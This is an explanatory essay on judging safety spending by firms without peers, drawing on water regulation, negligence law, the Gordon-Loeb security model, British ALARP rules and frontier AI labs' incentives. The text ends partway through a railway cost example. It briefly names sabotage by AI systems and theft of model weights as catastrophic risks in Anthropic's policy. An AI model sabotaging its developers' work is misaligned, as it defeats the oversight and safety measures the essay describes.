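# Judging Whether a Firm's Safety Spending Is Adequate When It Has No Comparable Peers

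## What adequate safety spending means and what peers normally supply

Safety spending is the money, staff time and equipment that a firm devotes to keeping its activities from harming people, property or the environment. For a railway, this includes signalling and track inspection; for a water company, replacing old pipes; and for an AI company, testing its models before release and guarding them against theft. Regulators, courts and investors usually judge whether a firm spends enough by comparing it with a peer group, meaning firms similar enough in task, size and conditions that their costs can serve as a standard. If a dozen comparable water companies each spent about £40 a year per customer on renewing pipes and a thirteenth spent £15, the gap would be a reason to question whether the thirteenth was spending enough.

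Some firms have no peer group. A country may have a single rail network operator or a single space agency. Only a handful of companies, the frontier AI labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they are racing one another. Judging the safety spending of firms without peers takes other methods. The choice of method depends on what the judge wants to know, because "Did the firm spend properly?" combines three questions.

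### Adequacy, efficiency and prudence

Spending is adequate if it is large enough, and used well enough, to reduce risk to a stated acceptable level. It is efficient if the firm could not have achieved the same reduction for less money. A spending decision is prudent if it was reasonable given what the firm knew, or should have known, when it made it.

The answers can differ. Suppose a gas pipeline operator surveys its whole network with the best inspection tool on the market, pays a competitive price for the survey and repairs every defect it finds. Later a main bursts because of a kind of corrosion that no tool could detect at the time. The operator was prudent, and quite possibly efficient, but its spending was inadequate if the true risk had been above the acceptable level. A neighbouring operator that skipped the survey but happened to own sound pipes would have made an imprudent decision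 even though its risk was acceptable.

The Independent Water Commission's 2025 *Final Report* on the water industry of England and Wales gives a real example. Since its 2014 price review, Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator, had given each company a single allowance for running costs and capital works so that managers could look for the cheapest mix. A company that spent less than its allowance on renewing its assets could count the difference as "efficiency savings" and use the money elsewhere or pay it out as dividends. The Commission thought this risked rewarding companies for neglecting renewal. A company that neglects renewal looks efficient in the regulator's accounts, but its spending may be inadequate. It has not been efficient either, because it did less renewal rather than the same renewal for less money, but a regulator that measures spending and not the condition of the pipes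 cannot tell which of these happened.

### What the regulator cannot see

The firm knows its costs and risks better than any outsider does. Economists call this information asymmetry, and it is the regulator's basic problem. *Using regulatory benchmarking techniques to set company performance targets* (Nillesen and Pollitt, 2008) describes it for electricity networks. The regulator often does not know the company's detailed costs, operating conditions or real scope for savings, and cannot observe how hard its managers try. The company therefore has a reason to argue that conditions such as climate or terrain would make costs high even for an efficient operator, in the hope of higher prices or softer targets.

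AI developers have the same advantage, and they also know more than outsiders about the risk itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property and security.

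A regulator can accept the firm's figures and reimburse them, an approach called cost recovery. Allowed revenue is then operating expenses plus depreciation plus a return on all the capital invested (Agrell and Bogetoft, *Regulatory Benchmarking*, 2017). Each pound saved on operations lowers revenue by a pound, so the firm has no reason to save it, and because the return grows with the capital, the firm gains by overbuilding. Regulators respond by searching the accounts for imprudent or unreasonable items, but the burden of proof then falls on the regulator, which knows less than the firm.

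### The yardstick rule with four firms, two and one

Peers offer a way round this. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed that the price a regulated monopoly receives should depend on the costs of identical firms. In its simplest form, which Agrell and Bogetoft set out, the allowed revenue of firm *k* is the average cost of all the others:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{h \neq k} C_h$$

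Here *K* is the number of firms and $C_h$ is the cost of firm *h*. The firm's own cost appears nowhere in its own allowance. Suppose four water companies do the same job at these costs, in millions of pounds:

| Firm | Own cost | Allowed revenue (average of the other three) | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 104 | +20 |
| B | 90 | 102 | +12 |
| C | 102 | 98 | −4 |
| D | 120 | 92 | −28 |

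If firm D now cuts its cost by £9 million, its allowance stays at £92 million and it keeps the whole saving. Under cost recovery it would have kept nothing. The regulator needs only four sets of accounts, not knowledge of how to run a waterworks. Shleifer showed that under such a scheme each firm chooses the socially efficient level of cost reduction. He also showed that the scheme extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, so if firm D has hillier ground, the regulator can adjust for that. Shleifer noted that a similar scheme was already in use. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, was paying hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis group.

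With only A and D left, A's allowance is D's cost, £120 million, and D's is A's cost, £84 million. Any unusual cost at one firm now passes in full to the other's allowance. A £30 million flood repair at D raises A's revenue by £30 million, whereas with four firms it would have raised it by £10 million. Collusion also gets easier. If both firms overstate their costs by £20 million, each receives £20 million more and loses nothing, because a firm's own reported cost doesn't affect its own allowance. Agrell and Bogetoft identify this danger where comparators are few and similarly regulated.

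With one firm, there are no other costs to add up and *K* − 1 is zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The regulator could use the firm's own cost instead, but allowed revenue would then equal reported cost, as it does under cost recovery.

Regulators that can compare similar firms tend to protect their ability to do so. Nillesen and Pollitt had 109 American utilities to compare. England and Wales had far fewer water companies, and Oxera's *Reducing regulatory judgement* (2011) recounts that Ofwat stressed the need to keep them independent of one another. From 2004, almost any merger between them had by law to go to the Competition Commission, which had to consider, among other things, whether the merger would harm Ofwat's ability to compare companies.

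### Why safety is harder than ordinary cost

Shleifer's rule protects customers against a firm that spends too much. The usual fear about safety is that a firm spends too little, and then the rule's incentive to cut costs does harm. Firm D could have saved its £9 million by inspecting its dams less often, and it would still have kept the money.

A shortfall in safety spending is harder to notice than a shortfall in most products, because safety spending prevents accidents that customers would never see. Suppose one chemical plant has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The first has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a serious accident, and the second about 99%. An inspector can therefore learn very little from a clean decade about which plant is which, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other.

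A peer average can also be lower than what safety requires. Suppose each of four firms would need to spend £60 million a year to reach the acceptable level of risk, but they actually spend £27 million, £30 million, £33 million and £36 million. The highest spender is 20% above the average of the other three but 40% short of what it needs. Nobody could discover this shortfall from the peer data, however good the statistics, because the data don't include the £60 million figure.

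Something similar seems to have happened in the English and Welsh water industry. Ofwat set its allowances for maintaining assets largely from historical spending and industry benchmarks, and the Independent Water Commission concluded that if past spending had been too low, this method could carry the deficit forward from one period to the next. Ofwat also rewarded or penalised business plans according to how closely they matched its own expectations, so a company that needed more than Ofwat expected took a risk by asking for it. The Commission also believed that government and regulatory pressure on bills played an important role in underinvestment between 2009 and 2024, according to Mondaq's legal digest, *Independent Water Commission Final Report*.

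Part of the Commission's evidence came from the water companies, which stand to gain from larger allowances, so the mechanism is better established than the size of the shortfall. The Commission still considered benchmarking necessary to protect customers from monopoly pricing, but recommended balancing it with judgement about each company's own assets and ring-fencing the money for renewal. Even in an industry with a fair number of peers, then, comparisons between companies could help judge efficiency, but judging adequacy required engineering knowledge of the company's own pipes.

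### Why frontier AI labs lack a usable peer group

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, rates nine AI companies. Nine companies' costs would be plenty for Shleifer's formula, but they would not be independent evidence of what safety requires, because all nine companies face the same pressures.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes fierce competition for market dominance among AI labs, in which short-term pressure to move fast conflicts with long-term safety. It also describes how the labs share a reputation, so that an AI counterpart to Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident, could devastate the whole sector. Each lab would pay the full cost of its own precautions, but its rivals would get part of the benefit.

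*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds another source of underspending in a mathematical model of one AI provider selling access to several competing firms. The provider may invest too little in safety because the fees it can negotiate return only part of the value its safety work creates. The model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it doesn't measure the underspending that worries regulators most. Still, if every lab is in roughly the provider's position, the average lab underspends too.

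Labs' own safety standards can also depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, manages catastrophic risk under a voluntary framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). An earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current version drops that commitment because, Anthropic argues, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic still plans to take some measures regardless of its competitors, and reserves the right to pause in any case, but other commitments now depend on them. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that have, or nearly have, a highly capable model can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or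 exceed their level of risk reduction, delaying its own work if necessary.

A lab that sets its level of safety by looking at its rivals is no longer an independent benchmark for them, even though the argument about a lone pause may well be right. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the companies cite conditions about competitors. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether its own conditions apply, and an outsider with no legal power to demand the figures is in a worse position.

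Safety spending can also cover very different things. In Tsoy's model, one example of a safety investment is extra training data that makes a chatbot less likely to give bad legal advice. Anthropic's policy concerns biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Two labs could each report $100 million of safety spending without having bought any of the same things. Anthropic says that one developer's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Any figures on the labs' staff or computing power are hard to compare for the same reason.

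Finally, there is no record of the catastrophes that frontier safety work is supposed to prevent, so spending can't be checked against past losses. Waiting for such a record would mean letting the catastrophes happen. A motor insurer, by contrast, can compare its prices with a long history of claims. A record of lesser AI harms has begun to form, and the Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of wrongful-death suits over chatbots.

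### What a ranking can and cannot settle

A handful of labs is still enough for a ranking, and the Institute has produced one. Seven outside experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. Mistral came last at 0.33. Even if the exact scores are unreliable, the gap between first and last is wide enough to be informative.

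A comparison can also show what is feasible. Once one lab runs a safeguard at a bearable cost, its rivals will struggle to claim that the safeguard is impossible. Anthropic's policy includes a version of this idea. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to catch up, though it does not promise to delay a release in the meantime.

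Statisticians can also respond to a shortage of peers by using more years of data, since ten years of data on five firms give fifty observations. Oxera reports that when researchers replaced two of 22 water companies with one merged company in a model of this kind, the estimates lost hardly any precision. Adding years works only if the relation between costs and their causes stays stable, as it did in water for seven to ten years. Frontier AI lacks that stability. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026.

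Even a perfectly accurate ranking would not show whether the top lab's safety effort is adequate, because the order could stay the same if every lab halved its effort. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by asking its reviewers to grade against absolute standards. The best grade in the index for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, is a D+. That grade depends on the reviewers' own idea of what would be sufficient, which a comparison among the nine labs could not have supplied.

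It also assesses practices more than spending. The Institute works mainly from public information and cannot verify what companies claim. It says it cannot assess their investment in cybersecurity to protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and the Institute admits it has trouble telling whether a lab is doing little or just disclosing little.

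Without peers, each question needs its own evidence. To judge adequacy, an assessor can compare the cost of a measure with the harm it prevents, and audit the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. Disclosed figures on staff and computing power, and economic models of how much a lab ought to spend, are less direct evidence of adequacy. To judge efficiency, the assessor needs to estimate what a hypothetical efficient firm would spend, or find comparators in another country, another industry or the firm's own past. The evidence on prudence is mostly in the firm's own records of what it knew, considered and decided at the time.

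## Comparing the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents

Someone judging a firm without peers can still compare the cost of each safety measure with the expected loss it prevents. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A warehouse with a 2% chance each year of a $10 million fire has an expected loss of $200,000 a year. If sprinklers costing $60,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.5%, they would reduce the expected loss by $150,000 a year, so the owner should install them.

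Suppose a gas suppression system would cost another $60,000 a year and cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.1%, removing only $40,000 of expected loss. The owner does better with sprinklers alone, even though the two systems together cost $120,000 and remove $190,000. This is why economists compare cost and benefit at the margin. The firm should keep spending as long as each extra dollar removes more than a dollar of expected loss, and stop when it no longer does.

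### Judge Hand's formula

American negligence law has a version of this rule, which comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The case concerned the Anna C, a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. Two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines badly, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. The tugs that came to help had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left the evening before. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for the sinking.

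Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the injury *L* that would result, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner was liable if *B* < *PL*. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the owner should have expected some careless work in a busy wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges. The court held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse, and made the owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking. It did not decide whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night.

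To apply the marginal rule, a court has to compare *B* with the reduction in *PL* that the missing precaution would have brought. Read literally, the formula compares *B* with the whole expected loss, which is right only if the precaution would remove the risk entirely. In the warehouse, a gas system would cost $45,000 a year and remove $40,000 of the $50,000 expected loss that remains after the sprinklers. The literal formula would make an owner liable for going without the system, because $45,000 is less than $50,000, even though the system would cost more than the loss it prevents.

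Hand also judged the risk as the owner should have seen it before the accident, so his formula tests prudence and not adequacy.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Hand's formula deals with one precaution at a time. To work out a whole budget, an assessor needs to know how fast the probability of harm falls as spending rises. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a model of this for a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list, and noted that it could also shed light on other assets. The firm chooses its spending *z* to maximise

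$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z$$

The symbols are:

- *v*, the vulnerability: the probability that an attack would succeed if the firm spent nothing more on security
- *z*, the extra money the firm spends on security
- *S*(*z*, *v*), the probability that an attack would succeed after the firm has spent *z*
- *L*, the potential loss, equal to *tλ*, where *t* is the probability that someone attacks and *λ* is the money the firm loses if the attack succeeds

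The expected loss without extra spending is *vL*. The term in brackets is the fall in the probability of a breach, so multiplying it by *L* gives the expected loss that the spending prevents. Subtracting the spending, *z*, leaves the net benefit.

Gordon and Loeb assume that spending nothing leaves the vulnerability at *v*, and that a perfectly safe set stays safe whatever the firm spends. Each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, and no finite sum brings it to zero. The net benefit then peaks where

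$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}\,L = 1$$

which is the marginal rule again: the last dollar removes one dollar of expected loss.

One of the functions they study is *S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1), where *α* measures how productive the spending is. Take a firm with *v* = 0.5 and *L* = $400 million, and suppose for simplicity that an attack is certain, so that *L* is simply the size of the loss. Let *α* be 1 per $10 million, which means that the first $10 million halves the probability of a breach. The expected loss at the start is $200 million. In millions of dollars:

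| Spending | Probability of a breach | Expected loss remaining | Removed by the last $10 million | Spending plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 200 | – | 200 |
| 10 | 25% | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 20 | 16.7% | 66.7 | 33.3 | 86.7 |
| 30 | 12.5% | 50 | 16.7 | 80 |
| 40 | 10% | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| 50 | 8.3% | 33.3 | 6.7 | 83.3 |

The optimum lies between $30 million and $40 million. Solving the marginal condition gives

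$$z^* = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha v L} - 1}{\alpha} = \$10\text{ million} \times (\sqrt{20} - 1) \approx \$34.7\text{ million}$$

At that point the firm still faces an 11% chance of a breach and an expected loss of $44.7 million. The marginal rule finds the level of spending with the greatest net benefit, but it does not establish whether an 11% risk is acceptable. To judge whether the spending is adequate, someone has to set the acceptable level of risk separately.

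The two can differ greatly. In another family of functions that Gordon and Loeb examine, *S* = *v*^(*αz*+1), highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With *L* at $400,000 and *α* at 0.00001 per dollar, the best policy is to spend nothing whenever *v* is above about 0.7. By this calculation, a firm with a 90% chance of a breach would be right to leave it at 90%. That may be sensible for a trade secret that is bound to leak anyway, but a regulator could hardly accept it for a reactor or a dangerous AI model, where the alternative is not to run it at all.

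### The 37 percent ceiling

In the example, the firm spends an amount equal to 17% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both of their families of functions, optimal spending never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. This result has become a popular rule of thumb.

It is easiest to derive when each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same percentage, so that *S* = *ve*^(−*kz*). Optimal spending as a share of expected loss is then (ln *x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*. When *x* is below 1, protection reduces the risk too little to be worth buying. When *x* is very large, spending a small share of the expected loss buys nearly all the protection available. The optimal share peaks at 1/*e*, or about 37%, when *x* = *e*. For the function in the worked example, the peak is lower, at 25%.

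The ceiling does not hold for every function that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) considered threats that a firm can eliminate at some price *b*, using functions of the form *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*. He found cases within the original framework where the optimal investment is close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped the requirement that the second derivative of *S* be continuous, he found cases where it is close to 100%.

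Suppose complete protection costs $190 million, and each dollar spent towards it reduces a $200 million expected loss by the same amount, about $1.05. The firm should then spend the full $190 million, which is 95% of the expected loss and well above the ceiling. Willemson recounts that Hausken had already broken the ceiling in another way. He dropped the assumption of steadily diminishing returns and used curves on which early spending achieves little and later spending achieves more.

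Baryshnikov showed in 2012 that the ceiling does hold for a much wider class than Gordon and Loeb's two families. Its condition is that *S* be log-convex in spending, which means that no dollar cuts the remaining risk by a larger percentage than the dollar before it. The proof is short. Let *s* be the fraction of the original risk that remains at the optimum. The average rate of percentage reduction up to that point, ln(1/*s*)/*z*\*, must be at least as high as the rate at that point, which the marginal condition fixes at 1/(*svL*). Rearranging gives

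$$z^* \le vL \cdot s\ln(1/s)$$

and *s* ln(1/*s*) is never more than 1/*e*.

Safety work can easily fail this condition. If a thief has ten ways to steal an AI model's weights, closing nine may do little because the thief can use the tenth, so most of the benefit comes from closing the last one. The ceiling also doesn't hold when there are fixed costs, and Gordon and Loeb say their result depends on the firm already having some security in place. If the firm in the example first had to pay $60 million for a secure building, its best total spending would be $94.7 million, 47% of its expected loss, and it would still be $60 million better off than if it spent nothing.

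Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) nevertheless apply the rule to AI agents in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They advise that the budget for human review, automatic cut-offs and record-keeping should not exceed a third of the expected harm from an agent's actions, and they consider a programme that spends more over-insured. This advice is too strong, because they do not address the counterexamples and they concede that nobody has measured the harm an unreviewed action causes. The rule would also not help a firm accused of spending too little, because it sets an upper limit on the optimal budget under certain conditions, and a budget below that limit may still be far below the optimum.

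### When a firm can lose less than it can destroy

The loss in Gordon and Loeb's model is the firm's own. Harm to other people counts only if the firm has to pay for it, and a firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a breach at the firm in the example would still do $400 million of damage, but the firm is worth only $100 million. The firm would then use *L* = $100 million, and its optimal spending would fall to $10 million × (√5 − 1), about $12.4 million.

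| | Firm that can lose $400 million | Firm that can lose $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Spending chosen | $34.7 million | $12.4 million |
| Probability of a breach | 11.2% | 22.4% |
| Society's remaining expected loss | $44.7 million | $89.4 million |
| Spending plus society's loss | $79.4 million | $101.8 million |

The smaller firm is spending the right amount for its own interests. The last dollar it spends reduces its own expected loss by one dollar, but society's by four. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, in which someone who could not pay a court's judgment in full has too little reason to take care. The gap between the firm's optimum and society's widens as the potential damage grows. If the breach could do $40 billion of damage, society's optimum would rise to about $437 million, while the firm's would stay at $12.4 million.

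These figures assume that the firm pays for any damage it causes, whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule like Hand's, the gap can be smaller. If a court knew that the right level of care was $34.7 million, a firm that spent that much would owe nothing after a breach. The $100 million firm could instead spend $12.4 million and face an expected payout of $22.4 million, but the total is about the same, so it would be indifferent between the two. Only a firm with more to lose would clearly prefer full care. This all depends on the court working out the right level of care, and the court is as short of information as the regulator.

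The damage from a catastrophe caused by a frontier AI model could easily exceed the value of the lab that built it. A lab might therefore show an assessor an honest and competent cost-benefit analysis and still be spending far too little to protect everyone else, if it counted only its own losses in *L*.

### Britain's gross disproportion test

British safety law counts harm to workers and the public whether or not the firm could pay for it, and it favours safety when weighing that harm against the cost of prevention. Employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty specialists usually call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a collapse in a mine roadway killed a miner. It said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting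 it, and escapes the duty only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, quotes this passage in its guidance.

The burden of proof thus falls on the firm, which may refuse a measure only if

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit}} > \text{disproportion factor}$$

No court has ruled on how large the factor should be, and HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis leave it to judgement in each case. HSE's nuclear and major-hazard inspectors used as a starting point the figures it gave the Sizewell B nuclear inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), the current guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, repeats these factors.

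If a regulator applied a factor of 10 to each extra dollar in the Gordon-Loeb example, the firm would have to keep spending until an extra dollar removed only ten cents of expected loss. Its budget would rise from $34.7 million to about $131 million, or 66% of the expected loss. The choice of factor can therefore affect the budget as much as the estimate of risk does.

Comparing a safety measure's cost with its benefit requires a money value for the deaths and injuries it prevents. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values preventing a fatality at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, and doubles this for deaths from cancer. The figure converts small changes in risk into money, so removing a 1 in 100,000 chance of death from one person is worth about £13. The fatality value covers the human cost, lost output and medical expenses, and HSE raises it each year with the growth of national income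 per head.

HSE works through the example of a chemical plant with a remaining life of 25 years and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion:

| Harm from one explosion | Number | Value of preventing each | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
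| Total | | | £9,283 |

Eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely, so it might be reasonably practicable for the company to spend up to about £93,000. This limit is far below the £37 million of harm an explosion would do because the chance of an explosion in 25 years is only 1 in 4,000. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit would be about £930,000. Decades without an explosion would not reveal the difference, as with the two chemical plants compared earlier.

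HSE partly addresses this by noting that estimates can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company used the extreme value, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to refuse the measure. At the chemical plant, a £200,000 safeguard would cost about twice the limit, so the company would not have justified refusing it, though it might have if the safeguard cost £300,000.

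A company that wants to avoid a measure also has a reason to exaggerate its cost. HSE therefore allows only costs that are necessary for the measure and rules out "gold plating". The operator of an oil platform that stops production for repairs can't count the oil as lost if it will pump the same oil later. ONR lets operators count lost profit during a shutdown, but not the cost of a shutdown that would have happened anyway. ONR also disregards whether the operator can afford the measure, so a poor firm has to meet the same standard as a rich one. An inspector still has to enforce that standard before an accident, because a firm with few assets has little to fear from damages afterwards.

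In the British system, neither regulator lets a firm use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or to reject relevant good practice, meaning the controls that usually satisfy the law in similar circumstances. Good practice settles most decisions without any calculation. But applying it means comparing the firm with others, and ONR concedes that it helps less in novel situations, where it is only a starting point for a more detailed case. A firm without peers therefore has to rely more on calculation, even though it is likely to have the least data.

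The test also has critics who think it makes firms spend too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce told the government in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that ALARP sometimes pushes risks ever lower for negligible benefit. One of its examples is ONR's radiation objective for people living near a nuclear site, 0.02 millisieverts a year. The figure comes from dividing a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death by an assumed 5% risk per sievert. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, over a hundred times as much. The objective is only the point at which ONR stops pressing for improvements, so it doesn't prove that operators overspend. But the taskforce also found operators reluctant to argue that a risk was low enough, even when the regulator was plainly being cautious.

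The taskforce recommended replacing the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that in 2011 a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed substantially the same replacement to the taskforce. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government chose to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, after consulting on how to keep the present level of protection. It aimed to finish by the end of 2026. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) reported in August that many of the more significant reforms were still to come. For now, a factor of 10 is better evidence of how regulators have reasoned than of what a court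 would require.

### Unknown probabilities and unbounded losses

All these calculations need a probability and a loss. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find the probabilities, and they exclude catastrophic losses. They assume that a firm cares only about the average outcome, which they think is unrealistic for a large enough disaster because decision-makers would pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. A frontier AI lab's worst risks fall outside the model because their probabilities are hard to estimate and the losses would be catastrophic.

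Uncertainty about the probability of a breach makes the optimal budget uncertain too. If the expected loss in the worked example could be anything from $20 million to $2 billion, the optimum runs from about $4 million to $131 million. Uncertainty about what safety work achieves is even harder to handle. With the expected loss back at $200 million, suppose halving the probability of a breach takes $1 million instead of $10 million. The optimum is then $13 million. If halving takes $100 million, the optimum rises to $41 million, but if it takes $250 million, the optimum is zero, because even the first dollar spent reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar. A small safety budget could therefore mean that protection is very cheap, that it hardly works, or that the firm is negligent. Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions describes any real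 case.

If losses are unbounded, the expected loss may be infinite. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $2 billion one, a 1 in 4,000 chance of a $4 billion one, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $1 million to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. Any measure that made all of these disasters slightly less likely would pass the marginal test, however much it cost.

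An assessor can still learn something by running the calculation backwards. Instead of estimating the probability, the assessor works out how large a reduction in probability would justify the cost:

$$\text{break-even reduction} = \frac{\text{cost of the measure}}{\text{loss if the harm occurs}}$$

Suppose a safeguard costs £13.4 million and would make it harder to use an AI model in an attack that could kill 10,000 people. At HSE's 2003 value, preventing the deaths alone is worth about £13.4 billion, so the safeguard's benefit matches its cost if it lowers the probability of such an attack by 1 in 1,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, a reduction of 1 in 10,000 is enough. If experts put the chance of an attack anywhere between 1% and 5% but agree that the safeguard would remove at least a tenth of it, the reduction is at least 1 in 1,000, and the lab should buy the safeguard even if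 the experts can't agree on a more precise estimate.

The loss in this calculation is a lower bound because it leaves out injuries, economic damage and any larger attack. These omissions can only make the safeguard look worse, so a measure that is worth its cost on the lower bound would also be worth it on the full loss. The method is therefore good for identifying measures a lab should have taken. It is much weaker for showing that a lab was justified in refusing a measure, because that requires an upper bound on the benefit, which doesn't exist when the loss is unbounded. An assessor also can't add up the benefits of many safeguards as if each were the only one, since each safeguard leaves less risk for the next to remove.

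Break-even analysis fails when some experts' estimates fall above the threshold and others' fall below it. If some put the chance of an attack at 0.01%, removing a tenth of it is a reduction of 1 in 100,000, which is too small to justify the safeguard even with the factor of 10. The analysis also stops being useful when the stakes are extreme, because almost any measure that might work would pass. Valued at HSE's rate, the deaths of eight billion people come to about £10.7 quadrillion, and the same safeguard would break even at a reduction of 1 in 800 million. Ranking measures by the risk they remove per dollar, as California's cost-benefit ratio for utilities does, would then show which to buy first but not how many to buy.

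ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, also lets inspectors consider the hazard itself before its probability where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. At an AI lab, this would mean finding out what harm a stolen or misused model could do, and what barriers there are against it, before debating how likely that harm is.

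## Modelling what a hypothetical efficient firm would spend

A cost-benefit test can show that a safety measure is worth its price, but not whether the firm could have bought the same safety for less. An assessor would normally check that by comparing the firm with its peers. If it has none, the assessor can model a hypothetical efficient firm and compare the real firm's spending with what the hypothetical one would spend. Electricity regulators have tried this most often, because each distribution company, which runs the local wires, is a monopoly in its own area.

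### Which benchmarking methods work with few comparators

*The role of benchmarking in incentive regulation* (Pollitt, 2026) describes four main ways to compare a firm's costs with a benchmark. Activity benchmarking looks at a single function or task, such as running an IT department or repairing a network fault. Matching pairs the firm with a similar one and compares indicators such as staff per customer. Model analysis uses an engineering model to design an efficient network for the firm's actual customers. Frontier analysis uses data on many firms to estimate the lowest cost at which any of them could do the job, and scores each firm by its distance from that cost.

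Frontier analysis needs many firms because it compares each one with others that face similar conditions. In a small sample, a company can score as fully efficient simply because no other company resembles it, and each extra factor the analysis allows for, such as terrain or customer density, makes this more likely. Separating inefficiency from luck takes even more data. When researchers tried it on 22 European transmission operators, the estimates were too unstable to use.

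The other three methods can work with few comparators, and Pollitt thinks they are very valuable where domestic comparators are hard to find. Matching needs only one good comparator, though for a national monopoly it usually has to come from abroad. Norway, for example, compared its transmission operator with Sweden's. Activity benchmarking can draw on other industries, since a power company's IT department does much the same work as a bank's. It is less useful for a task that hardly anyone else performs, such as testing whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

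In principle, an engineering model needs no other firm for comparison. Frontier Economics' *Benchmarking techniques and practices for electricity and natural gas network operators* (2023), a consultancy's report for the Dutch regulator, says that engineering models can work with smaller samples than statistical ones, but that complex engineering models are less transparent and take more work. Germany, which has only four electricity transmission operators, has applied an engineering model to them.

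### Building a reference cost model

A reference cost model, which economists also call a norm model, uses tasks and unit costs to calculate what a hypothetical efficient firm would spend. Suppose a railway operator with 5,000 km of track and no domestic rival spends £20 million a year on finding and repairing cracked rails.

The assessor first defines the required output, which is to inspect every kilometre of track ultrasonically four times a year and repair every serious defect. This requires 20,000 km of inspection a year. The number of repairs depends on the state of the track, and the assessor assumes one serious defect for every 10 km inspected, or 2,000 repairs a year. The assessor takes unit costs from suppliers' quotes and past contracts. The assessor then adds 15% for overhead, such as management and training, and a further 10% for contingencies.

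| Item | Volume | Unit cost | Cost (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 20,000 km | £300 | 6.0 |
| Repair | 2,000 defects | £8,000 | 16.0 |
| Overhead (15%) | | | 3.3 |
| Contingency (10%) | | | 2.5 |
| Total | | | 27.8 |

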